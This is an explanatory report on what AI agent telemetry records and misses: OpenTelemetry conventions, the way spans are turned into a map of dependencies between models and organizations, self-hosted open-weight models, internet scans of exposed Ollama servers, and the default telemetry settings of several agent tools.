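# What AI agent telemetry does not see: self-hosted models, untraced deployments and calls between organizations

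## What do agent traces record, and how are they turned into a dependency map?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by calling AI models, software tools or other agents, with limited supervision from a person. The agent and the services around it can record which model received a request, which tool ran, how long each step took and whether it failed. Engineers call these records telemetry and collect them mostly for routine reasons, such as finding out why an answer was slow or why the monthly bill rose.

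Each recorded call is also evidence that one party relies on another, so anyone who gathers enough calls can draw a dependency map. This is a graph whose nodes are models, agents, tools and the organizations that operate them, and whose edges show who relies on whom. Suppose the agents of forty companies all depend on one model. An outage there would stop all forty at once, but no company can tell from its own records that the others depend on the same model. A map would show this shared point of failure and, more generally, how concentrated the market is. When somebody finds a flaw in a model version or an attacker takes over a tool, the map would also show where the problem could spread next.

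A dependency map has all the many gaps in the records it is built from. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, and a firm that runs one itself leaves no entry in any model provider's logs. Other firms switch telemetry off, discard most of it to save storage, or lose the identifier that would link their records to the next organization's. It is easiest to see where these gaps arise by following a single request from start to finish.

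### One business trip

A company runs an AI travel agent for its staff, and an employee asks it to book a trip to Oslo. The agent sends the request to a hosted model, which its provider runs and sells access to over the network. The call passes through a gateway, which routes the company's model calls and tracks their cost. The model returns a request to use a booking tool.

A second firm, the booking firm, operates that tool. The tool relies on the booking firm's own agent, which makes three calls to an open-weight model. The booking firm self-hosts this model, meaning it runs the model itself, in this case on machines rented from a compute provider. The booking agent returns an itinerary, and the travel agent calls the hosted model a second time to write the confirmation.

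Software that keeps a record of all this does so in spans. A span is the record of one operation, such as a single model call or tool call. It has a name, a start and an end time, a set of labelled values (attributes), an ID of its own and the ID of its parent, the operation that set it off. It also carries a trace ID, which is the same for every span that belongs to one request. All the spans with one trace ID make up a trace. If everything works and both firms record everything, the trip to Oslo leaves nine spans:

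```
invoke_agent travel-agent                    (company)
├── chat hosted-model                        (company)
├── tools/call book_trip, client side        (company)
│   └── tools/call book_trip, server side    (booking firm)
│       └── invoke_agent booking-agent       (booking firm)
│           ├── chat open-weight-model       (booking firm)
│           ├── chat open-weight-model       (booking firm)
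│           └── chat open-weight-model       (booking firm)
└── chat hosted-model                        (company)
```

The brackets show who makes each record. The tool call appears twice because the caller and the receiver each write down their own side of it. (The gateway can add spans too; the tree leaves them out.)

Someone has to add instrumentation, the code that observes an operation and creates a span for it. The application then exports its spans, usually to a collector, a program that receives telemetry from many sources, filters or batches it, and forwards it to a searchable database. Many firms pay an observability vendor to run that database. Most of the common tooling comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. Its components include programming interfaces, a protocol, instrumentation, the Collector, and the semantic conventions, which define the names and meanings of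 attributes (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

### What the conventions put in a span

The conventions on generative AI matter most for a dependency map because they determine whether a span holds enough information to identify both ends of a call.

For a model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require only two attributes in every case, the kind of operation (such as `chat`) and the provider's name. The span should also include the requested model if the instrumentation knows it. The conventions recommend recording the model that responded, the server's address and the token counts. The provider name is the only field about the other party that is always present, and the conventions warn that it "may differ from the actual model provider". Many services accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a client library written for OpenAI can send requests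 to a server unrelated to OpenAI. If the booking agent uses such a library to reach its own machine, its three spans could plausibly carry the provider name `openai`.

The server address would often reveal that a model is self-hosted, since it can be a private network address like `10.1.2.80`, one of the documented examples. But an operator can leave it out. The reference list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fifteen well-known provider names, from `anthropic` to `x_ai`, but none for Ollama, vLLM or llama.cpp, which are commonly used to run open-weight models. Custom values are allowed, so the booking firm can label its model correctly if it makes the effort.

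Under the conventions, a fine-tuned model should have a more specific name than its base model, which is sensible for debugging. But if the booking firm fine-tunes its model and names the result `trips-v3`, no standard attribute links `trips-v3` to its original model family, so someone has to supply that link from another source.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define separate spans for creating an agent and for invoking it, which record the agent's name, ID and version where the application provides them. The span kind is `CLIENT` if the agent runs on a remote service and `INTERNAL` if it runs in the caller's process. Developers choose the name, so two unrelated firms can easily both have an agent called `support-router`.

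Tool call spans contain the least information. An `execute_tool` span can hold the tool's name, description, type and call ID, but none of the listed attributes identifies the organization that runs the tool. The company's records might show a call to `book_trip` without showing that another organization runs it. Separate conventions cover the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to reach outside tools. *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from the database vendor Greptime, shows MCP spans with a session ID and the transport used, which help match the two sides of a call.

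Agent traces leave out prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results unless the user opts in, because they are large and often sensitive. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows that the coding assistant in VS Code exports only metadata, such as model names, token counts and durations, unless the user asks for content. Metadata is mostly enough for a dependency map, since an edge needs only two names and a count. The map does need a tool's arguments when they are the only place where the real counterparty appears, as with a generic "send web request" tool.

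### Is this a finished standard?

Reports conflict on whether OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are stable. The project's overview page, *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, lists their status as "Development" and includes a transition plan for the period before a stable version. Greptime reported the same status in May 2026, but Shah (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, reported on 22 June that the project had stabilized the conventions that month.

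The evidence is against Shah's claim. In June, version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI conventions into their own repository, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). The old page on model spans, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, now holds only a notice of the move. Wang checked the new repository on 21 August for *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), written for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, and found that its status was still "Development" and that it had no official release. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, a consultancy's assessment, agrees on both points. Shah probably mistook the move for a release. Shah's sample code also labels the provider with `gen_ai.system`, a field that version 1.37 had already replaced with `gen_ai.provider.name`.

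Because the vocabulary is unfinished, several vocabularies are in use at once, which matters to anyone counting edges. Under the transition plan, older instrumentation should keep emitting its old format by default, so current software can go on sending `gen_ai.system` for years. A program that looks only for `gen_ai.provider.name` will miss those calls. Groves (2026), an engineer at the observability vendor Datadog, describes teams that believe they emit version 1.37 but actually send older or non-standard data. For its own product on AI applications, Datadog asks for traces in version 1.37 or later, or in the rival vocabulary OpenInference.

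### From spans to edges

Turning a pile of spans into a graph takes five steps.

1. Group the spans by trace ID, and use the parent IDs to rebuild the tree. The trip to Oslo gives one tree with nine spans.
2. Read the caller and the callee of each call. The callee is in the span. The caller usually is not: the standard model-call span has no field for the agent that made the call, so the program has to climb the tree to the nearest `invoke_agent` span. From either `chat hosted-model` span it reaches `travel-agent`.
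3. Name the callee properly. The program combines the provider name, the model name and the server address, and matches them to an organization and a model family. Most of the guesswork is here.
4. Count the calls between each pair, and count each call once. The client side and the server side of `book_trip` are two spans but one call. The conventions help a little: if other instrumentation already tracks a tool call, the MCP instrumentation should enrich that span and create no second one, as Greptime explains.
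5. Add up over all traces. If *n*<sub>t</sub>(*u*, *v*) is the number of calls from *u* to *v* in trace *t*, the weight of the edge is *w*(*u*, *v*) = Σ<sub>t</sub> *n*<sub>t</sub>(*u*, *v*).

In the true graph for one trip, the travel agent points to the hosted model with weight 2 and to the booking tool with weight 1. The booking tool points to the booking agent with weight 1, and the booking agent points to the open-weight model with weight 3. After a thousand such trips, the weights are 2,000, 1,000, 1,000 and 3,000.

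Two dependencies need separate handling. The gateway sits on the edge between the travel agent and the hosted model, but it should have its own node because the travel agent stops if the gateway does. The booking firm also depends on its compute provider, but renting a machine is not a call, so it produces no span. That edge has to come from a contract, an invoice or an IP address.

### What each party would draw

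Nobody in the example holds all nine spans. The company and the booking firm each export spans to their own database, and the other parties see traffic, invoices or copies.

| Party | What it can see | Graph it could draw from one trip |
|---|---|---|
| Company (deployer of the travel agent) | Its own four spans | Travel agent → hosted model (2); travel agent → booking tool (1) |
| Model provider | Two requests from a customer's account, with their content | Company → hosted model (2) |
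| Gateway operator | The model calls that pass through the gateway | Company → hosted model (2) |
| Booking firm (tool provider, and deployer of the booking agent) | One incoming call and its own five spans | Unknown agent → booking tool (1) → booking agent (1) → open-weight model (3) |
| Compute provider | Rented machines, hours of use, volume of network traffic | Booking firm → compute provider, with no model in the graph |
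| Observability vendor of the company | Whatever the company exports | The same graph as the company's |

The trip took five model calls, but the company's data contain only two of them, both to the hosted model. Nothing in the company's graph shows that calls are missing, because the booking tool appears at the end of a line, just as it would if it were a simple database lookup. Suppose the company now signs up a second booking firm as a backup, and that firm runs the same open-weight model as the first. The company's map would show two independent suppliers, even though a fault in the model would disable both.

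The model provider has slightly more information than its row shows. The travel agent's second call includes the conversation so far, which contains the name of the booking tool and the itinerary it returned. The provider therefore has some evidence in customer content that a booking tool exists, but that content doesn't necessarily show who runs the tool or what other systems it uses.

A gateway is a good place to record model calls because it covers every application that uses it. Wang, whose employer sells a gateway, acknowledges that local planning, retrieval, tool work and any call that bypasses the gateway need instrumentation elsewhere. If the company also routes its tool calls through the gateway, the operator's graph gains one edge but still ends at the same point as the company's.

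Only the booking firm can include the open-weight model in a dependency map, and only if it has chosen to record its own agent. If both firms were customers of the same observability vendor, the vendor might be able to build a more complete map than either firm. But it would normally keep their data in separate accounts, and it would still need a way to tell that the two sets of spans belong to the same trip.

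### Coverage, and four ways to lose an edge

The table shows that the parties differ in coverage, the probability that a given piece of activity appears in the data at hand. For an edge to be covered, both ends must also be identifiable. If *c*(*u*, *v*) is the coverage of calls from *u* to *v* and *w*(*u*, *v*) is the true weight of that edge, the expected count is *c*(*u*, *v*) × *w*(*u*, *v*). The true weight stays unknown unless someone can estimate *c*. Coverage depends on the vantage point, the place from which a party observes. From the company's vantage point, calls to the hosted model have a coverage of 1 if the company records everything, and calls to the open-weight model have a coverage of 0. From the booking firm's vantage point, these values are reversed.

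Four different things can push coverage below 1, and they call for different remedies.

The plainest is that nobody ever recorded the call. Some agent frameworks come with instrumentation and others depend on outside tools for it, as OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* points out, and the conventions themselves tell developers to instrument by hand any tool call that the automatic kind misses. Many won't. With a hosted model there is at least a second chance, because the provider keeps its own log of requests. The booking firm is its own provider, so if it adds no instrumentation and its model server keeps no log, the three calls leave nothing for a mapmaker to read. (A model server that accepts connections from the open internet may still turn up in a scan.)

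Instrumentation may also exist but be switched off. The VS Code assistant can emit a full trace of every interaction, but in OpenTelemetry's walkthrough the user first has to set an option to `true`. Switching off only message content matters much less, because it removes the text but keeps the edge in the dependency map.

Sampling removes spans that the software created or would have created. Traces are bulky, so operators keep only some of them, choosing either at the start of a request (head sampling) or once the trace is complete (tail sampling). An operator who keeps a known share at random can scale the counts back up. But operators can also choose by a span's attributes. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that should be available when a span begins because they can matter for sampling decisions, including the provider name, the requested model and the server address. A firm watching its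 budget could therefore reasonably keep every call to an expensive hosted model but only one in a hundred to its own cheap one.

Finally, both sides may record the call but leave no way to join their records. The booking firm's five spans join the same tree as the company's four only if the travel agent passes along its trace context (identifiers usually sent in a header called `traceparent`) and the booking firm accepts it. Greptime describes the common failure with MCP tools, in which the agent and the tool's server produce separate traces with nothing linking them. All nine spans would then exist, but even someone who obtained both databases would see only a travel agent that calls a tool and, separately, a booking agent that works for an unknown caller. Spans that use outdated field names can be similarly useless to a program that looks for other names, even though they are in the database.

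The company cannot tell from its own four spans whether the booking firm never instrumented its agent, turned off the export, dropped the trace through sampling, or has a complete record of the trip under another trace ID. An empty dashboard likewise looks the same whether nothing happened or the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

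## What record do self-hosted open-weight models leave?

The three calls to the open-weight model are the easiest in the Oslo trip for an outsider to miss, because the booking firm is both the customer and the provider. Some records of the model exist outside the firm, but nearly all of them date from before the model answers its first request.

The three programs that commonly run such models suit different machines. Ollama downloads and starts a model with one command and is popular on personal computers. llama.cpp runs compressed models on ordinary hardware. vLLM is for servers with powerful graphics chips (GPUs) and many simultaneous users.

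### From the download to the first call

Suppose the booking firm gets its model from Hugging Face, a large public hub for model files. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub picks certain files in each model's folder and counts every request its servers receive for them, including requests for information about a file that don't download it. This count can be far higher or far lower than the number of machines running the model. The firm could copy one download to a hundred servers, while an automated test might download the same file every night without the model ever serving a customer.

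No single hub has the full count either. llama.cpp downloads from Hugging Face by default, but its instructions show how to switch to ModelScope or another site with one setting. Ollama has its own model library, and its *Privacy Policy* (2026) lists IP addresses and "model download metadata" among the things the company may collect. Even the booking firm's own managers get limited records from Hugging Face, whose *Download Analytics* shows an organization's administrators how many bytes each member downloaded, but not which models.

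The next record may come when the firm starts the model. By default, vLLM sends an anonymous usage report to its developers. vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* shows an example that lists the cloud provider (Google), the GPUs (two NVIDIA L4s), the model's architecture (`OPTForCausalLM`) and other technical configuration. The report does not include prompts or the names of the organization and model. If the booking firm ran its fine-tuned `trips-v3` with vLLM's default settings, the vLLM team would learn that somebody had started a model of a certain architecture on a certain kind of rented machine. The firm can turn the report off.

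Ollama's policy is vaguer. The company says it has no access to prompts or responses processed locally, but may collect "limited device and usage metadata", such as app version and request counts. It is unclear whether those counts include requests to local models. If they do, they are the closest thing any outsider has to a record of local calls. But a count without the name of an agent or organization would not provide an edge on a dependency map. llama.cpp has an `--offline` option that prevents network access.

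By default, calls to a self-hosted model never leave the machine. Ollama's *FAQ* gives the default address as 127.0.0.1, port 11434. A computer uses 127.0.0.1 to reach itself, so no other machine can connect to a program that listens only there. llama.cpp's server uses the same address with port 8080, according to Debian's *README.md*, a copy of the server's manual. A firm that spreads the work over several machines has to open the server to its internal network, but the requests still don't pass through a model provider or an outside gateway.

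The operator can keep its own records. vLLM has a metrics page that includes token counts labeled with the model's name, as Red Hat's *Viewing AI Inference Server metrics* shows. llama.cpp has a metrics page too, but the operator has to enable it. vLLM can also produce OpenTelemetry spans. In vLLM's setup guide, the operator enters the address of the collector that should receive them. That address can belong to an outside company such as the observability vendor Langfuse, whose tutorial *vLLM Integration* explains how to send it the spans. So nobody outside learns of individual local calls unless the operator decides to export records of them.

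An agent that runs on a local model can still leave records elsewhere when it uses tools. If the booking agent checks hotel prices on a public website, the website logs a request from the booking firm's address. The log would not normally show that a model was involved, let alone which one.

The agent's brand is also weak evidence of which model it uses. Ollama can launch coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode and connect them to local or cloud models, according to Real Python. llama.cpp's server accepts requests in Anthropic's format as well as OpenAI's. Counting every installed copy of Claude Code as dependence on Anthropic's models would therefore miscount the copies that run on other models.

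### What an internet scan found

Ollama listens only on the local machine by default, but an owner can open it to the whole internet by changing one setting. Some do so to reach a home computer from elsewhere, and others probably don't realize what the setting does. A scanner can then find the machine by sending short requests to many internet addresses and noting which ones respond as Ollama does.

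The answers are fairly informative. Ollama's *List models* documents a request that returns the name, family, number of parameters and quantization of each installed model. (Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits, so that the model fits in less memory.)

The largest published scan of this kind is *Silent Brothers*, released in January 2026. It was produced by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and Censys, a company that scans the internet. Over 293 days, apparently from about March to December 2025, the scan recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 unique Ollama hosts in 130 countries and on 4,032 autonomous systems (separately run networks).

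Roughly 23,000 of these hosts, 13% of the total, were observed more than 100 times each and account for nearly 76% of all observations. The 36% that the scanner found only once account for less than 1%. Hosts at small cloud companies tended to stay online and to have a model running when the scanner checked, while hosts on home and telecom networks had more models installed but ran them less often.

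The hosts also reported what their models can do and how the owners had packaged them:

| Property | Share of hosts |
|---|---|
| Advertises tool calling | over 48% |
| Advertises the specific combination of text completion and tools | 38% |
| Has a "thinking" model, which reasons in steps before it answers | 26% |
| Has a model that accepts images | 22% |
| Uses the 4-bit format Q4_K_M | 48% |
| Has models in the range of 8 to 14 billion parameters | 26% |
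| Has 20 or more models installed | 1.46% |

At least 201 hosts had standard prompts that told the model to ignore its safety restrictions. About 5,000 hosts had broad capabilities and an average uptime of 87%. SentinelLABS considers these 5,000 the most useful to their owners and the most attractive to attackers, who could use them without paying or logging in.

### How many machines is that?

The figure 175,108 is a cumulative count, and far fewer hosts were online at any one time. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) counted about 21,100 on a single day in September 2025. The longer scan recorded 7.23 million observations over 293 days, or about 24,700 a day. If the scanner recorded each reachable host roughly once a day, the average daily number of hosts was close to Censys' count.

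Part of the gap between the daily and cumulative counts is real turnover, as people try Ollama and then shut it down or close the port. Another part is probably double counting, because internet providers often give home customers new addresses, and a scanner that identifies hosts by address would then count the same machine again. A machine that got a new address every week would appear as about 42 hosts over the 293 days. SentinelLABS placed 56% of its hosts on fixed-access telecom networks, which include home internet providers, so double counting could inflate the cumulative count a lot. Scanners can also undercount, since several machines in one office may share a public address.

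Some of the hosts may not be real Ollama servers. In the snapshot, over half of the hosts were in one Amazon network, and over 70% of the hosts in that network had 49 or more services open. No host at Hetzner, the next largest network, had more than 26 open services. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. After Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, about 10,600 instances remained.

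SentinelLABS doesn't say whether it removed honeypots from the long scan. If it left them in, they would probably make up a disproportionate share of the 23,000 persistent hosts, since decoys tend to stay online. Honeypots may have affected the long scan less than the snapshot, because large cloud companies held only 32% of the hosts in the long scan, while one Amazon network held over half in the snapshot. But home machines with changing addresses could equally have lowered the cloud companies' share.

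Censys also sent two harmless prompts to the 10,600 remaining instances, and about 1,500 answered at least one. Timeouts may explain many of the failures, so 1,500 is a low estimate of the working servers. The count of hosts therefore ranges from 175,108 down to about 1,500, depending on how a host is defined.

### Observations are not calls

SentinelLABS writes that the persistent hosts generate the majority of "activity", and press reports repeated the word. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reverses the finding at one point, crediting a small set of transient hosts with most of the activity. This activity consists of the scanner's own sightings of hosts. A host that was online every day with no users would collect hundreds of observations, while one that served a million requests in an afternoon and then disappeared might collect one. The 76% figure therefore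 measures uptime and can't be used to weight the edges of a dependency map.

The data don't show whether the hosts that advertise tool calling are connected to any tools, although SentinelLABS describes them as "wired to interface with external software". A course page from FAUN.dev, a site for software developers, explains that the `tools` tag on a model in Ollama's library means the model supports structured tool calls. Such a model can write a request to use a tool, as the hosted model did in the Oslo example, but the program that called the model has to run the tool. That program may be on another machine or may not exist. A host would count towards the 48% even if its owner had downloaded a tool-capable model only for private chats.

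The share of hosts that serve agents could also be higher than 48%, because an agent can ask a model without the tag to write its tool requests as ordinary text, and llama.cpp advertises tool use for "~any model". The scan roughly shows how many exposed hosts could conveniently support an agent. Counting the hosts that actually serve agents would require logs from the hosts or from the tools that their agents call.

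A bigger limitation is selection, because the scan covers only Ollama servers whose owners changed its default settings. It would miss a bank that runs vLLM behind a firewall, and a student who runs Ollama on a laptop with the default settings. Nobody knows what fraction of owners expose their servers, so the total number of installations can't be estimated from the scan. If 10% did, the 23,000 persistent hosts would imply 230,000 persistent installations, and if 1% did, 2.3 million. The exposed group also probably includes more hobbyists and careless administrators, and fewer large companies with a security team, than owners as a whole.

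### Scattered machines, shared models

The SentinelLABS report describes an ecosystem in which "distribution is decentralized, but dependency is centralized". Thousands of separate owners run the machines, and no company can switch off or monitor them all, but the models come from a handful of laboratories. SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion" because it thinks AI rules are mostly designed for the opposite case, in which regulators can hold a few central operators to account.

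If this is right, it matters a great deal for dependency maps. The shared dependence would be strongest exactly where nobody has call records.

The data support the first half of the claim moderately well. The hosts are spread across thousands of networks, but they also cluster. According to SecurityWeek, China had about 30% of them and the United States just over 20%, and SentinelLABS found 30% of the Chinese hosts in Beijing. Large cloud companies held about a third of all hosts, and a cloud company can switch off a customer's machine.

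SentinelLABS also reports that 16% to 19% of the hosts, depending on the classification, had no label for the kind of network they were on, and it treats nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. That understates the problem for a dependency map, because a label such as "telecom" identifies the type of network, not who runs the machine. The internet or cloud provider may know who runs it, but a scan generally won't show it, so most of the other four fifths have no known operator either.

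The evidence for the second half is that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families, in that order, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, unique hosts or host-days (one host on one day). This means that short-lived hosts didn't produce the ranking. But all three methods count models installed on the same machines, not how much they are used. The ranking also doesn't measure concentration, since the three families could hold the top places with 60% of hosts each or with 15% each. Shares of hosts can total more than 100% because the typical observation found three or four models.

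SentinelLABS also doesn't explain how it assigned models to families. The family names may be architecture labels, since SecurityWeek gives the fifth most common one as "Nomic-Bert", which reads like such a label. On a test page for Ollama models by the developer attogram (2025), the architecture of `deepseek-r1:1.5b` is `qwen2` and that of `dolphin-mistral:7b` is `llama`. DeepSeek made its small R1 model by training an existing Qwen model further, so a flaw in Qwen's weights could well carry over. Mistral trained its own weights and used a design close to Meta's, so calling the model "Llama" would attribute it to the wrong laboratory. If the whole ranking uses architecture labels, the count that puts Llama first includes other developers' models.

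Many owners also have alternatives installed. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts, 23% of the total, and an owner who can switch quickly between them isn't very dependent on either. SentinelLABS suggests that owners may keep both for comparison or redundancy.

Self-hosted models depend on their developers differently than hosted models do. If Meta's servers went down, every downloaded copy of Llama would keep working, but the copies share any flaw in the weights and rely to some extent on Meta for future versions. SentinelLABS worries about such shared flaws, and about shared formats too. 48% of hosts use Q4_K_M, so a bug in how software handles that format could affect nearly half of them at once.

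This part of the argument seems sound, though SentinelLABS's explanation may not be. It attributes the convergence to limited memory, but Q4_K_M was the most common format everywhere, from home connections to the largest cloud companies, where memory is easier to come by. A simpler explanation is that people accept defaults. llama.cpp chooses Q4_K_M when the user names no format, and the example in Ollama's documentation uses it too. SentinelLABS also can't use this scan to measure how common Ollama, the most widely shared component, is, because the scanner looked only for hosts running it.

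SentinelLABS claims more than the scan supports. The scan shows that a few architectures and one compression format were very common on exposed Ollama hosts in 2025, among owners who otherwise seem to have shared little. It is not known whether the same is true of self-hosted models in general. Large private deployments could be much more varied, since they can afford bigger models, or less varied, if most firms choose the current leading model. In the Censys snapshot, about 87% of running models took up 10 GB or less, so the exposed hosts provide very little evidence about large models.

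### Open-weight models on other people's servers

A firm can use an open-weight model without running it. Many companies host such models on their own machines and sell access by the token, as providers of closed models do. If the booking firm moved its agent to one of these hosts, the host would record three requests from the firm's account, along with the model's name and the number of tokens. The three calls would be about as visible as the travel agent's calls to its own hosted model.

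The records would be in a different place, though. The provider of a closed model can usually count most of the model's use from its own logs and those of a few cloud partners. The developer of an open-weight model gets no record when somebody else hosts it, so use of one model family may be split among dozens of companies' logs. Anyone who wanted the total would have to persuade all of them to share data, and would still miss self-hosted use.

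Ollama's name is a poor guide to where a model runs, because the company is also a commercial host. Some models in its library are tagged `cloud` and run on Ollama's own infrastructure. The company says it processes prompts and responses for these models but doesn't store or log them, and that it keeps basic account information and limited usage metadata. That could well be enough to show that an account depends on the service, but perhaps not which model it uses. The user's local copy of Ollama passes the requests on, so an application that records only the address it called could report 127.0.0.1 for a request that a data center answered. A mapmaker would mistake this for self-hosting.

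Some arrangements are hard to classify. Censys found groups of Ollama instances at two technology companies, Enzu and Peg Tech, which seem to set them up for customers, but it couldn't tell how much control the customers have. If the company manages the server and the customer only uses it, the customer isn't self-hosting, but a log of the calls may still exist only if the company or the customer kept one.

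Statistics on "open-weight usage" from a gateway such as OpenRouter cover open-weight models on commercial hosts but leave out models that firms run privately. They can show how popular open-weight models are among people who buy access to models, but including private use could raise the open-weight share by an unknown amount.

### What share of AI work is self-hosted?

As of October 2026, there seems to be no sound public estimate of the share of organizations that self-host models or the share of agents' work that runs on self-hosted models. The available numbers measure growth or give a minimum.

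vLLM (2025) reported that GPU hours on its software rose about tenfold in the last six months of 2024, and named Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus and AI features at LinkedIn among the production uses. These examples show that major companies run models on their own servers, but the growth figure doesn't show what share of all model use is self-hosted. Use of hosted models was also growing quickly, and a tenfold rise from a small base could leave self-hosting at a few percent of the total.

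The numerator is also doubtful, because operators can turn off vLLM's usage reports, and those who care most about privacy are presumably the most likely to do so. Commercial hosts can also use vLLM to serve paying customers, and companies can use it to run private models that they never release. The reports in vLLM's documentation have no field to distinguish these uses from a firm running an open-weight model for itself, so even a complete set of reports would give a total for vLLM, not for self-hosting.

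The scans give a minimum number of servers. On one day in September 2025, at least 1,500 Ollama servers would answer a stranger's question, and perhaps 10,600 were real servers. Both numbers are tiny compared with the likely total, for the reasons above, and neither measures how much work the servers did.

The share of AI use that is self-hosted also depends on the unit of measurement. In the Oslo trip, one of the two organizations self-hosts (50%), and three of the five model calls went to the self-hosted model (60%). The share of tokens could be much lower, because the travel agent's second call includes the whole conversation so far, while the booking agent's calls might be short. Reporting that 60% of AI use is self-hosted would be correct for calls but would mislead anyone thinking of tokens or money.

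Surveys can easily lead readers to confuse the share of firms that self-host models with the share of calls that go to those models. Suppose 40 of 100 firms say they run open-weight models themselves, and each of the 40 sends 5% of its model calls to them. If all 100 firms make the same number of calls, 2% of calls are self-hosted. A survey would do better to ask each firm what fraction of its calls or tokens stays on its own machines, but a firm that keeps no record of those calls would have to guess.

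## What is lost when telemetry is off?

"Telemetry" can mean the operator's own traces, usage reports sent to the software's maker, or the logs that a model provider keeps. Switching one off usually leaves the others running, so a firm that keeps no record of its own model calls may still appear in the software maker's or model provider's records.

A developer can easily turn off tracing and still leave sensitive data in the provider's logs. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes trying to keep sensitive information out of the logs of an agent that used OpenAI's framework for writing agents, the Agents SDK. One setting removed the agent's traces from OpenAI's dashboard. The developer expected two more settings to stop the logging of model and tool data, but the information still appeared on another page of the dashboard. Those two settings probably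 control only the log that the software writes on the developer's own machine. OpenAI stores responses from its main programming interface for at least 30 days by default, and a developer has to turn that off separately with `store=false`.

### Which records could feed a map?

Tracing for the operator's own use sends spans to a collector that the operator chooses. If the booking firm turns it off, its five spans from the Oslo trip will be missing. Operator traces contain the most detailed edges, but a mapmaker would have to persuade each firm to share its traces.

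Usage reports go to the software's maker, who wants to know which features people use and what breaks. One maker can receive reports from thousands of operators, though it usually doesn't learn their names. Whether the reports can be used to build a map depends on their fields. vLLM's reports don't include the names of agents or tools, so they can't add an edge. CrewAI's *Telemetry* describes much richer reports from its framework for building teams of agents. By default, the company receives each agent's role, the name of its model and the names of its tools. No model provider had a log of the booking agent's calls, but if the agent ran on CrewAI, the company would learn that some agent relied on that open-weight model, though possibly not which firm ran it.

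A model provider's logs are tied to customer accounts, so they can show which company relies on which hosted model. Customers can't opt out of this record completely, because the provider has to receive a request to answer it. Zed, which makes a code editor, lets users turn off the usage metrics the editor sends, but requires data collection on its servers for the AI features it hosts.

Whether the provider may train on a customer's data is a separate choice from the telemetry settings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says that from 24 April 2026, prompts and code snippets from individual users of the coding assistant Copilot can be used for training unless they opt out. A user who opts out still sends every prompt to a hosted service. The training choice can affect how long a record is kept, though. Anthropic's *Data usage* gives a retention period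 of five years for individual users of its coding agent, Claude Code, who allow training, and 30 days for those who don't. Year-old transcripts would therefore come mostly from users who had allowed training.

### Defaults decide who gets counted

The Python SDK for MCP, which developers use to connect agents to tools, gained tracing on 31 March 2026. *Add basic OpenTelemetry tracing for client and server requests* (Kludex, 2026) added one span for the side that sends a request and another for the side that handles it. The SDK now always installs OpenTelemetry's programming interface, but its default tracer is a "no-op" that lets code start a span without recording anything. Spans appear only after the user configures a separate OpenTelemetry package to record and export them.

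If the company and the booking firm both upgraded and changed nothing else, they would have the code for both `book_trip` spans, but neither span would be created. Counting the tools that support tracing would therefore greatly overstate coverage.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, leaves tracing off until the user sets two variables and chooses a destination for the spans. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* shows that its coding agent, Codex, also exports nothing to the operator's collector by default. Both companies, however, turn on their own usage reports by default.

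Suppose only 5% of users change a setting. Recording that is off by default would then cover 5% of users, and recording that is on by default would cover 95%. The real percentage surely varies between tools, but the default would matter less only if many users changed it.

| Tool | What it sends by default | Recipient | How to switch it off | Difference for business users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Usage, speed and reliability metrics, without code or file paths; error reports | Anthropic; errors go to Sentry, an error-tracking service | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` and `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING=1` | Both usually off by default if the customer reaches Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft |
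| Codex | Anonymous counts and timings, with the model's name | OpenAI | `enabled = false` under `[analytics]` | None described; the setting applies to a machine |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Traces of agent runs | OpenAI, under the developer's API key | `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1` | Tracing unavailable under a zero-retention agreement |
| CrewAI | Model names, tool names, agent roles, task counts | CrewAI | `CREWAI_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=true` | None described |
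| vLLM | Hardware, model architecture and settings | vLLM's developers | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` | None described |

OpenAI's Agents SDK is unusual because it sends traces meant for the developer to the model provider by default. It has a separate setting for the tracing API key.

Claude Code's telemetry default depends on how the customer buys the model. A bank that already buys computing from Amazon and uses Claude Code through Amazon's Bedrock service is missing from the usage metrics even if nobody there made a decision about telemetry. Anthropic's desktop app, however, sends some operational telemetry by default when connected to outside clouds such as Bedrock, according to the company's *Telemetry and egress*.

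Claude Code also has a safety check that sends Anthropic the hostname of a website before the agent fetches a page from it. The check runs whichever company hosts the model, and turning off "non-essential traffic" doesn't stop it. If Anthropic kept these lookups, they would show which websites agents used, even for customers who believed they had turned everything off. They would undercount visits, because Claude Code reuses each result for five minutes.

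Switches can also fail to do what the user expects. CrewAI accepts `true`, `1`, `yes` and `on` as instructions to disable its reports and ignores any other value, so a user who types `disabled` will keep sending them. Another of its switches, `OTEL_SDK_DISABLED=true`, stops the reports to CrewAI but also stops all of the operator's own OpenTelemetry instrumentation in that program, so an operator who only wanted to stop the reports could lose their own traces.

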